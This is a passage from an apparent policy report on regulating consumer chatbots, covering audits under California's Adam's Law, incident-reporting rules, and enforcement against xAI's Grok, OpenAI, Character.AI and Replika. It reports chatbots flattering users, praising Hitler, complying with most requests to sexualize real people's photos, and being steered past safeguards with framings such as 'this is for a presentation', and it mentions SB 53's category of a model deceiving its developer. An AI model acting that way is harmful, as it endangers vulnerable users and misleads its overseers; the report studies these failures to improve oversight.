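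Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Families can sue over violations of the rules on crisis protocols, default settings and harmful replies, but only if the child suffered actual harm. Emotional harm must amount to serious distress, and financial harm must exceed $1,000. Families cannot sue under the law merely because a provider skipped its risk assessment or audit. Earlier versions expressly allowed punitive damages, but the enacted text does not mention them.

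### Who audits the auditors

An audit under Adam's Law examines whether the provider has suitable policies and follows them. The auditor must describe the safeguards and the tests the provider ran on them, but the law does not require the auditor to talk to the chatbot. An audit could therefore confirm that the provider followed its testing plan without revealing that the plan missed a serious fault.

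Adam's Law contains two alternative audit sections, and which one applies depends on another bill, AB 1405. One section requires the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury and forbids the provider from making payment depend on those results. The other has neither rule and applies if AB 1405 takes effect by January 1, 2027. Newsom also signed AB 1405, so the section without those rules should apply, although the official summary of Adam's Law still mentions perjury.

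CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes California's rules for AI auditors. The state must open a registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and from then on nobody may conduct a legally required AI audit without registering. Auditors may not review their own work or have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They must disclose any important evidence they could not obtain. Anyone can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the registry. Licensed accountants can mostly follow their own profession's rules instead.

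These rules have gaps. Large providers must have their existing chatbots audited for the first time by the day auditor registration becomes compulsory. The detailed rules cover only registered auditors, so they may not apply to audits finished before then, although Adam's Law still calls for an "independent" auditor. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from working for a company for a year after auditing it. The enacted version bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting a job there only while they are working on the audit.

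Providers choose and pay their auditors, and under AB 1405 reasonable payment is not by itself a conflict of interest. Suppose an auditor charges $500,000 per audit and hopes to audit the same provider five times. If the provider drops the auditor after a harsh first report, the auditor loses $2 million in later work. Banning fees that depend on an audit's results would not solve this, because the provider could pay the full fee for the harsh report and then hire someone else. It would help more if the state assigned auditors, paid them from a common fund and had a second auditor repeat some of the tests.

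According to the California Legislature, an earlier version of Adam's Law would have made the attorney general set standards for auditors and procedures for assessing compliance. The enacted law dropped this requirement. AB 1405 directs auditors to follow widely recognized standards, but only where suitable ones exist. A third law, SB 813, may eventually help supply them. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that it became law on the same day as AB 1405. According to the California State Senate, it sets up a voluntary system of independent organizations that assess AI products, and working groups to help identify safety standards.

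The public will see only a high-level summary of each audit, which the provider must post within 90 days of receiving the report. The attorney general gets a summary too, and a company officer must attest that it is accurate, though not under penalty of perjury. The attorney general can request the full report only with cause, which may be hard to establish from the provider's own summary. Even then, the provider can redact trade secrets and private information, and the report stays confidential. Earlier versions would have sent every full report to the attorney general and required an annual public report on the audits.

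Providers have some legitimate reasons for secrecy, since a detailed list of successful bypasses could help users defeat the safeguards. But a provider could safely publish which version it tested, how it defined each harm, how many conversations it ran, how long they were, and how many failed. Outside researchers could then run similar tests on the app and compare the results.

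## Reporting incidents after release

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o passed its tests, and the fault became obvious only after people started using it. Incident reporting is meant to catch failures like this. It can also warn other providers whose chatbots may fail in the same way, and show whether a fix continues to work.

In December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system passed the warning to TWA. Chatbot providers are in a similar position today. If users discover that one chatbot will describe dangerous diets when they say "this is for a presentation," the same phrase may work on other companies' chatbots, and those companies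 might not hear about it until someone is hurt.

### From detection to follow-up

To detect failures, providers screen messages with fast filters as they arrive, recheck flagged messages with slower programs, and periodically review stored conversations, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). Software does not catch every failure. The paper cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents.

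Staff then rate how serious the failure is, which determines who looks at it and how soon. The industry has no common scale, so one company might treat a conversation as an emergency while another files it as a minor policy breach.

If the law requires it, the provider next notifies an authority. Article 73 of the EU AI Act lets a provider send an incomplete report first and finish it later, and gives the authority seven days to take appropriate measures. The provider must investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. Before it notifies the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule would be useful for chatbots because, although quickly rewriting the hidden instructions may protect users, investigators cannot rerun the conversation that went wrong unless the provider keeps the old version.

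California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, requires much less information. According to Counsel Stack, a report must give the incident's date, a short description, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. A developer could provide all of this without saying what it had changed, so the state would have nothing to check later.

Publication and follow-up are the weakest stages. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, collected 9,705 entries from three public incident databases and classified the reported responses in 6,893 of them. They started from an existing list of safety measures but had to add several categories, including one for avoidance and denial. Their data cover what organizations reportedly did or promised. Someone would have to follow up to find out whether the organizations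 carried out these responses and whether the responses worked.

### Twenty reports and one reply

Users can report a bad reply directly to the provider. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes how the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) tested OpenAI's reporting form for the European Union in September 2025. CCDH researchers created an account for a fictional 13-year-old girl in Dublin and held two conversations with ChatGPT, one about suicide and self-harm and the other about eating disorders. The next day they used the form to report the 20 most harmful replies individually, choosing the matching category for each.

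They watched the girl's inbox for two weeks. OpenAI answered once, after seven days. Its message did not identify the report it was answering, address the harmful reply or explain what the girl could do next.

If the 20 reports had been independent, the researchers could be 95 percent confident that OpenAI answers fewer than about 22 percent of such reports. But all 20 came from one account in one day, and OpenAI's software may have grouped them or treated them as spam, which would make the test closer to a single trial than to 20. OpenAI may also have reviewed the reports without replying. The result is good evidence that OpenAI served this user badly, but weaker evidence about how it handles reports in general.

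A better test would send one report from each of 200 accounts over several months. Testers could also repeat the reported prompts later to see whether the chatbot's replies had become safer, which matters more than whether the provider acknowledged the reports. Still, a 13-year-old who reports a dangerous reply and hears nothing has little reason to report the next one, and the provider loses information that its filters cannot replace.

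### What the laws cover

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has written a definition of an AI incident for governments and databases to share. It covers events in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to health, infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The definition is broad, but it does not oblige anyone to report. The binding rules are narrower:

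| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of "high-risk" AI systems | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law | 2 days for infrastructure or widespread legal violations, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; dangerous deception of the developer by its own model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
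| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | The same "critical safety incidents" as California | 72 hours, in the version signed in December 2025 |

SB 53 defines frontier models, the largest ones, as those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act applies from 2027. An early version of the RAISE Act had its own threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but Sidhu and colleagues report that New York later adopted California's definition.

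In the EU, Article 73 formally took effect on August 2, 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and days earlier the EU had postponed the rules that define them. The amending regulation, published by the Council of the EU (2026), delays those rules until December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028, for systems in products such as medical devices. Article 73 therefore appears to have nothing to apply to until those rules take effect. The Act also required guidance on incident reporting by August 2025, but the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) offered only a draft for comment that September.

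Even after 2027, Article 73 will probably not cover most chatbot conversations. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), stand-alone high-risk systems are those used in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. Companionship is not one of these fields. A therapy chatbot sold as a medical device could count as high-risk, but for such devices Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, while deaths fall under medical device law.

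As of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required AI-specific incident reports, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). Some countries get reports through older laws instead. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that reporting duties tend to use channels borrowed from existing regulation, so they apply to companies that were already regulated for other reasons.

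### One death under each law

Suppose a 16-year-old dies by suicide in January 2027 after months of conversations with a general assistant, much as the Raines allege happened to their son. The provider trained the underlying model and is large enough for every law to apply to it. The table assumes the same facts in Europe, California and New York:

| Rule | Would a report be due? | From whom, and to whom? | Would the public learn of it? |
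|---|---|---|---|
| OECD definition | No, although the death fits the definition | Nobody has to report | Only through the news |
| EU, Article 73 | No, and probably not after 2027 either | If it applied, from the provider to the EU's AI Office | Article 73 does not require publication |
| EU, Article 55 | Possibly | From the model's developer to the AI Office | Not necessarily |
| SB 53 | Almost certainly not | If it applied, from the developer to California's Office of Emergency Services | Only as part of anonymous yearly totals |
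| RAISE Act | Almost certainly not | If it applied, from the developer to New York State | Not necessarily |

Article 55 of the EU AI Act offers the best chance of a report. It requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk," roughly the most powerful ones, to report serious incidents. The Act counts a death as serious even if an AI system led to it only indirectly. But the developer could deny that its chatbot played any part. Mengesha and colleagues also point out that nobody has to publish these reports or combine them with those filed under Article 73.

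If Article 73 did apply, the report would go to the AI Office because the same company made both the model and the chatbot, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The maker of a companion app built on another company's model would usually report to a national authority. Regulators investigating two similar deaths might therefore each start with a different part of the evidence.

The death fits none of the categories in California's SB 53. Nobody stole the model, and a chatbot that answers a user's messages has not escaped its developer's control in any ordinary sense. The death is also not a catastrophe, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Fifty-one similar suicides would probably not qualify either. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of SB 53 with the EU AI Act that found no way under either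 law to add up related incidents that each fall below the threshold.

The boy's parents could report his death themselves. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal where developers and members of the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents. But his death would not qualify as one just because his parents reported it. The complaint channel that Adam's Law requires by 2028 will be a better place for reports like theirs.

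If the state did accept a report, outsiders would learn little from it. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. Starting in 2027, the state will publish anonymous, combined information once a year (McGuireWoods, 2025), so a parent choosing a chatbot could not tell from it which company had the incidents.

The narrow definition keeps thousands of reports about hurtful replies from getting in the way of an emergency office that needs to respond quickly if someone steals a dangerous model. But legislators could have sent reports of ordinary harms to a different office. In June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advised the state that reports of harm after release could help regulators act under laws they already have. A consumer-protection agency could use a report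 of this boy's death in that way, which makes it a much more natural place to send the report than California's emergency office.

### What should trigger a report

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a death as soon as it suspects that the system caused the death, and within 10 days of becoming aware of the serious incident. A "serious incident" is defined as one that an AI system directly or indirectly led to, so a provider that believes its chatbot did not contribute to a death could argue that it never became aware of a serious incident. The provider might also not hear of the death until the family sues months later.

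It would be better to require a report whenever a family, doctor, coroner or court filing makes a credible claim that a chatbot contributed to harm, rather than wait for proof. In the earlier example of 14 suicides per 100,000 heavy users, no family could prove its case from statistics alone, so an authority that required proof might never receive the reports. If it received all 14 and knew the number of users, it might notice that 10 would have been normal. US drug companies must already report suspected reactions to their drugs without first establishing the cause, and a report does not count as an admission that the drug was responsible.

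The evidence in such a report would be very private. A suicidal teenager's conversations may mention friends, abuse or a parent's illness, and removing names may not make them anonymous. A description such as "a 16-year-old in a town of 3,000 people" could still identify someone. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymous data.

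Deleting everything would protect privacy but leave nothing to investigate. As a reasonable compromise, the provider could preserve the full conversation, show it only to investigators, and publish the chatbot's version, the kind of failure and the correction. The EU's 2026 amendments move toward this by letting the AI Office order companies it supervises to retain data and documents.

Near misses are harder to handle because there are so many. Neither the OECD's definition of an incident nor Article 73 includes them. SB 53 includes one kind, in which a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The AI Incident Database accepts "near harm" events, so it can include cases like Vidhay Reddy's.

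OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had around 850 million weekly users that December, so this would be

0.0015 × 850 million ≈ 1.3 million people a week.

Mengesha and colleagues infer from OpenAI's figures for late 2025 that 8 percent of such conversations went badly. At that rate, ChatGPT would produce about 100,000 near misses a week if each of these users had one such conversation. OpenAI measured the rate on deliberately difficult conversations, so the real number may be much lower, but even 10,000 a week would be too many for an agency to read. The agency could instead require individual reports only for deaths and serious injuries, and collect monthly totals and a random sample for near misses.

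### What a rising count means

More reports do not necessarily mean that chatbots are getting more dangerous. If *E* is the number of conversations in which a harm could happen, *h* the share in which it does and *r* the share of those that someone reports, the number of reports is

N = E × h × r.

Incident reports can rise even as a chatbot becomes safer, because more people use it or journalists pay more attention. The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents of all kinds in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Schwab and colleagues. Those totals do not show whether AI systems became less safe, more people used them, or journalists paid more attention.

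Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate them for US users who talked to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They estimated the number of such conversations, and the number in which the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. They then searched two incident databases for matching entries:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
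| Conversations with a harmful or inadequate response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share that went badly | 60% | 33% |
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Matching entries in the OECD's incident monitor | 8 | 77 |

On these estimates, the total number of bad conversations rose by about two-thirds, or 1.6 million, while the chance that any one conversation went badly fell by almost half. Anyone who looked only at the last two rows would conclude that the problem had grown dramatically. A provider deserves some credit for the lower rate, but the increase in the total also matters.

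The estimates are rough. Nobody publishes the number of these conversations, so Mengesha and colleagues combined user counts, web traffic and OpenAI's 0.15 percent figure. The estimated improvement is based entirely on OpenAI's grading of its own models, which the researchers applied to every other company's chatbot too. If companion apps popular with teenagers did not improve, the average would not show it. Using uncertainty ranges they chose themselves, the researchers estimated a 59 percent probability that use rose while harm per conversation fell, and a 10 percent probability that both rose. The remaining cases showed no clear pattern.

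The databases' counts are also hard to interpret. The OECD monitor had 77 entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general news stories. In the AI Incident Database, some entries covered thousands of people, so its 12 entries for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Nearly all of these came from two entries, one of which was based on a statement by OpenAI about suicidal users.

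Clear rules for counting incidents would help. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 602 candidate records of failures and security flaws in AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks instead of only talking. They merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487 records, each with a permanent number. They recorded that someone was actually harmed in 87 of the 92 failures that happened without an attacker, but in only 2 of the 199 cases where security researchers had responsibly disclosed a flaw. A database's overall rate of harm therefore depends heavily on who sends in the reports.

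A registry should merge reports when two newspapers describe the same death, but it should keep repeat incidents separate because outsiders most need to see those. It could give each event its own number, link it to earlier events of the same kind, and record the date of any claimed fix.

Luck still limits what small counts can show. If *a* reports arrive in the month before a fix and *b* in the month after, chance can explain a difference of up to about

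2 × √(a + b).

If reports fall from 40 to 30 after a fix, the drop of 10 is weak evidence that the fix worked, because chance alone could produce a difference of about 17. Growth in use could also hide a real improvement. If the number of conversations rose by half, 30 reports would be equivalent to 20 at the old level of use, half the earlier rate. To judge a fix, outsiders therefore need the number of relevant conversations as well as the number of reports. Providers have that figure, and publishing it would reveal nothing about any particular user.

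### Aviation, medicine and automated vehicles

After the crash near Dulles, the US government created the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others report mistakes and hazards to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration, which enforces the rules, generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within 10 days. People therefore report near misses they would otherwise keep to themselves, and NASA can warn every airline about a hazard.

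The effect of aviation incident reporting on deaths is difficult to measure. Flying is far safer than it was in the 1970s, but collision warnings, better engines and better training arrived in the same period. NASA also states that the reports cannot be used to estimate how often a problem occurs or whether it is becoming more common (Kumar et al.).

Medicine has clearer examples of reporting that prevented harm. US doctors began giving babies a new rotavirus vaccine, RotaShield, in 1998. By July 1999 the national reporting system had received 15 reports of a dangerous bowel blockage in vaccinated infants. Health officials recommended suspending its use that month, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October. Further studies confirmed the link. Fifteen reports could not prove the vaccine was to blame, but they were enough to make officials stop and check, partly because officials knew roughly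 how many babies had received it and how common the blockage normally was.

However, medical reporting misses most adverse drug reactions. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that a median of 94 percent went unreported. A sudden, unusual injury soon after a vaccination is also much easier to notice than a suicide after six months of conversation, since suicide has many causes and was common among teenagers before chatbots existed. A chatbot reporting system would probably be better at finding strange new failures than at measuring a small rise in a familiar harm.

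Automated vehicles are the closest comparison to chatbots, because their software also changes after release and a few companies hold most of the data. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, and it publishes much of what it receives. But these reports may not be honest. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise dragged an injured pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco, and Cruise's first reports to the agency left out the dragging. The crash was on video, though, and in November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a collision.

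The reporting order has produced useful public data, but it is hard to show that the order reduced crashes. The agency's crash counts do not include how far each company's cars have driven, so they cannot give a crash rate on their own. Counts of chatbot incidents have the same problem. Waymo, a competitor of Cruise, publishes its driverless mileage, which lets outsiders calculate its crash rates and compare them with those of human drivers. A chatbot provider could similarly publish how many crisis conversations it handles.

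The Cruise case also suggests that regulators should get the transcript of a harmful conversation, or at least the right to demand it, since a provider's summary may leave out the worst part. Aviation's promise of leniency would be harder to copy. Pilots have a personal reason to report hazards because they are on the plane, but a chatbot's mistakes don't endanger the engineers who build it, so protection from punishment might not be enough to get them to report. It could still help employees who are already worried. SB 53 protects whistleblowers at frontier developers, and extending similar protection to staff at companion chatbot companies would cover more of the people who see these conversations go wrong.

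## Whether enforcement changes what companies do

A regulator can know about every incident and still fail to get a product changed. Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI offers through his social network, X, is a good test of whether enforcement works. The chatbot failed publicly three times in eight months, and xAI announced a fix each time.

### Grok's first two failures

On May 14, 2025, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had asked about something else. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's hidden instructions, which it said "violated xAI's internal policies and core values," according to IT-Online. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI promised to publish the instructions, stop employees from changing them without a review, and have a team watch around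 the clock for bad answers. xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change in February, when Grok briefly ignored sources accusing Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. No regulator is known to have acted over either episode.

Less than eight weeks later, Grok was praising Adolf Hitler. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that Grok appeared to stop giving public text replies on the afternoon of July 8, and that xAI said it now banned hate speech before Grok posted. Publishing Grok's instructions, which was part of the May fix, did not prevent the failure, but it helped outsiders investigate by showing that xAI had recently told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims.

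Musk said that Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated" (PBS's *Musk's AI company scrubs posts after Grok chatbot makes comments praising Hitler*). Days later xAI instead blamed an update to code that fed into Grok (The Nightly's *Musk's xAI faces European scrutiny over Grok's 'horrific' antisemitic posts*). The company said it had removed that code and rebuilt the system to prevent further abuse (afaqs!'s *Elon Musk's Grok AI apologises for its horrific behaviour*). These explanations call for different fixes, since a chatbot that users can manipulate needs better training or filters, and a faulty update is a reason to test updates before release.

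A Turkish court issued an order that several outlets called a ban on Grok, but the order concerned insults to the president, the country's founder and religion. Grok was still accessible in Turkey afterward, according to Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025). The European Commission summoned xAI's representatives to a meeting, according to Swindle's *Twitter AI's Spree of Antisemitic Answers Provokes European Union Meeting* (2025). By then xAI had already apologized and announced its repairs, so bad publicity is a more likely cause of the July fix than enforcement.

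In a repeat incident that November, Grok falsely told French users that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection, and Paris prosecutors added the posts to an existing investigation of X. xAI replied "Legacy media lies" when The National (2025) asked about European concerns over hate speech.

### The sexualized images

In late December 2025, xAI released an image-editing feature that let X users undress people in photographs by typing a request. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images between December 29 and January 8, or roughly 190 a minute. About 23,000 of them appeared to depict children, according to *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026). In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) writes that there were "at least" that many images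 of child sexual abuse, but the figure is an estimate from a sample, so the true number could be lower or higher.

X first limited image generation to paying subscribers. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans, according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026), and the UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on January 12. A few days later, X said it had stopped Grok from editing real people into revealing clothing. Ofcom (2026) called this "a welcome development" but continued its investigation.

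The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that the change reportedly covered Grok's public replies but not the separate Grok assistant on X. The change also relied partly on geoblocking, which switches a feature off in particular places, and X said it was blocking such images where they were illegal. The block followed legal borders even though the bad publicity was worldwide, which is good evidence that the law affected at least where X acted. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X* also attributes the move beyond the subscriber limit to pressure from European regulators.

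The fix worked badly at first. Reuters reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and colleagues and asked Grok to sexualize them, often saying that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. The rate fell by about 14 points, from 82 to 67 percent. With so few requests, luck alone could produce a difference of up to about 18 points, so the drop may not reflect a real improvement. Other companies' chatbots refused the same kinds of request, so a working safeguard was clearly possible. (In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited a similar Reuters finding alongside news from Ofcom, but Ofcom has published no such finding of its own.)

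### The Dutch injunction

Offlimits, a Dutch organization that fights online sexual abuse, thought regulators were moving too slowly. It sent xAI and X a formal demand on February 4 and then sued them in Amsterdam. xAI argued that it could not stop all abuse and should not be penalized for what malicious users did, according to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026). Its lawyers also said strict safeguards had been in place since January 20.

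Offlimits used Grok to make a sexualized video of a real person from a single photograph on March 9, the same day the companies categorically denied that Grok could still produce such material. The court found this one success enough to raise reasonable doubt about the companies' claim that their safeguards were adequate, so it did not need to establish how often this happened. It also rejected the argument that only users were responsible, because xAI designs and runs the system and is therefore best placed to prevent the images.

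On March 26, 50 days after the demand, the court ordered xAI to stop generating sexual images of Dutch residents without their consent. The companies also had to explain in writing how they had complied. The court set a penalty of €100,000 a day, which the European Audiovisual Observatory says is capped at €10 million. Offlimits (2026) argues that the order applies worldwide in practice, because Grok does not check where the person in a photograph lives. No one appears to have run and published a test like the March 9 one since the ruling, so the ruling's effect on Grok is unknown.

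### Slower regulators

After almost eleven months, Ofcom has not reached a decision in its case. It can examine Grok's images on X but not everything the separate Grok app produces, because of the gap in the Online Safety Act that Ofcom (2026) acknowledged in February.

The investigation has led to one change at X. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says that some accounts whose users had not proved their age could still reach pornography on X, and that X fixed this immediately when Ofcom raised it. Enforcement fairly clearly caused the fix, because the fault was obscure and Ofcom found it by using its powers to demand information. But the fault was unrelated to the reports about Grok that had prompted the investigation.

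The European Commission opened its own case on January 26 (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three risk reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as low risk. She also cites reporting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Her findings suggest that the duty to assess risks did little at X while nobody enforced it.

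The EU has since banned AI "nudification" tools, with the ban taking effect in early December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule more than it needed to enforce existing ones. But the new ban is easier to apply than a general duty to assess risks, because an investigator can test whether a tool undresses people in images.

Oregon and Virginia sued Musk's companies X and xAI under their consumer-protection laws on November 23, 2026. Duncan (2026) says in *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok*, written for Oregon's Department of Justice, that the companies promoted X and Grok as safe while failing to prevent explicit deepfake images. Both states cite a "spicy mode" as evidence that the weak safeguards were deliberate. Focal News' *Oregon AG Sues Musk's X and xAI Over Grok's Explicit Deepfakes* (2026) reports that 35 attorneys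 general had earlier demanded safeguards. The suits came more than ten months after the worst of the images and are too recent to have changed anything.

### Character.AI closes its chats to minors

Character.AI made a much larger change than xAI did. On October 29, 2025, it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by November 25, with a two-hour daily limit until then. No law required this. California's SB 243 was not yet in force and did not ban companion chatbots for minors.

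In the preceding year, Megan Garcia and other parents had sued, and a judge had let most of Garcia's case proceed. In September, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, had ordered Character.AI and six other companies to explain how they protected children. California had enacted SB 243 in mid-October. The day before the announcement, two senators had proposed a federal ban on companion chatbots for minors.

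The company cited news reports and questions from regulators. It did not cite the lawsuits, but a defendant has good reason not to say that a lawsuit made it change its product, because the plaintiffs could use the admission. All these pressures together probably made serving minors look too risky. Nobody outside the company can say whether it would still have acted if one of them had been absent.

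The withdrawal also protects only the users Character.AI identifies as minors. A 15-year-old who passes as 18 can still use its chatbots, including the three that did so badly in the Singapore evaluation.

### Italy's orders to Replika and OpenAI

Italy's data protection authority, which has acted faster than most, ordered the maker of Replika in February 2023 to stop using Italians' personal data, citing risks to children. Replika removed erotic roleplay at about that time, which distressed many adults, and restored it for older accounts in March. The timing suggests that the order contributed to the removal, but the company might have been planning it anyway. When the authority fined the company €5 million in 2025, it found that the age checks introduced since the order were still inadequate.

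The order to OpenAI in March 2023 had a clearer effect. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, and the authority published conditions for lifting the order. To return to the market, OpenAI made the requested changes within a month. ChatGPT came back on April 28 with more information about privacy, a way to object to the use of personal data for training, and a question about the user's age. However, the changes were mostly about privacy, and a child could lie about their age.

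In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. By then the product changes had been in place for almost three years, so in this case the threat of losing access did more than the fine to change the product.

### The state suits against OpenAI

OpenAI announced parental controls a week after Adam Raine's parents sued in August 2025. It launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, about two months after Florida sued and weeks before California enacted Adam's Law. OpenAI was also under pressure from journalists, bereaved families and the FTC. Litigation and publicity very likely sped up these changes, but their effects are hard to separate because they came at the same time and the Raines' suit itself drew news coverage.

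The suit by eight states in October 2026 came after both launches, so it cannot have caused either. Levy reports that the states accuse OpenAI of hurting children and deceiving adults. Oregon filed its own suit in November. Newsroom America reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate said its research was helping Oregon's case, so outside tests can contribute to enforcement as well as news coverage. If these suits end in settlements, the states could require repeated testing by an outside laboratory, since a payment alone would not show whether promised changes lasted.

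### What the penalties are worth

The FTC's inquiry carries the least weight. The agency can use it to compel companies to answer questions and can publish what it learns, but it cannot fine them through the inquiry. The answers could still lead to an enforcement case.

Other authorities have the legal power to impose large penalties. The table applies these penalties to a hypothetical provider with annual revenue of $50 billion, assuming all of that revenue counts toward the penalty calculation.

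| Rule | Maximum penalty | Time the provider needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | 5 weeks |
| EU Digital Services Act | 6% of worldwide revenue | 3 weeks |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | 11 days |
| Dutch injunction against xAI | €10 million in total | 2 hours |
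| New York's S9051B | $25,000 per violation | 16 seconds per violation |

New York's penalty is small for a single violation, but the total depends on how a court counts violations. The penalty for 60,000 violations would match the AI Act's maximum, and a popular chatbot could flatter teenagers that many times in a day. A court might instead count one violation per child, or treat a faulty design as a single violation. The same uncertainty affects Virginia's suit over Grok, in which the state seeks $2,500 per willful violation, according to Focal News' *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk Companies Over Grok AI's Sexualized Imagery* (2026).

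S9051B's other remedies could hurt companies more than its fines. Bot Mutiny quotes provisions that let the attorney general seek a company's profits and the destruction of any algorithm trained on unlawfully obtained data. Retraining a model can cost far more than a fine. The law also makes affiliated companies share liability if they structured themselves to avoid it. The original bill would have let injured users seek punitive damages, but the law appears to allow no private suits, so nobody else can enforce it if the attorney general's office is busy or unwilling.

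Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, restrict their sale and fine the developers. These powers are strong, but the duties they enforce mainly concern documentation, copyright and severe risks, so the powers are of limited use against a chatbot that encourages a lonely teenager to depend on it.

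Announced fines can also go unpaid. Griffiths (2026), Ofcom's head of online safety, told a parliamentary committee in the letter *Online Safety Act* that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth more than £7 million. Two providers had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2 percent of that amount. Most of the fined companies were small and based overseas. Griffiths expects larger firms to pay because they usually have British assets that a court can seize. Ofcom cannot ask a court to block a site solely over an unpaid fine, and he suggests that Parliament change this.

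Large companies can contest a fine for years. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking the DSA's transparency rules, and the US government is joining Musk's challenge to the fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. But in July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan to comply with the DSA (MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026)). A company can apparently fight a penalty and still change its product, though approval doesn't show that X has carried out the plan.

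### What studies of similar rules have found

Chatbot laws are too new for good before-and-after studies, but rules protecting children on other online services offer some evidence. The UK's Children's Code, which took effect in 2021, requires online services to design their products with children's interests in mind. In a 2024 study for the London School of Economics and the 5Rights Foundation, Steve Wood counted 128 changes that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap had made for children's safety and privacy since 2017. They made 42 of these in 2021, more than in any other year. The timing is consistent with the code having worked, but the companies were also facing other laws and bad publicity, and a count of changes does not show that children became safer. Wood had been a senior official at the regulator that wrote the code, and 5Rights had campaigned for it.

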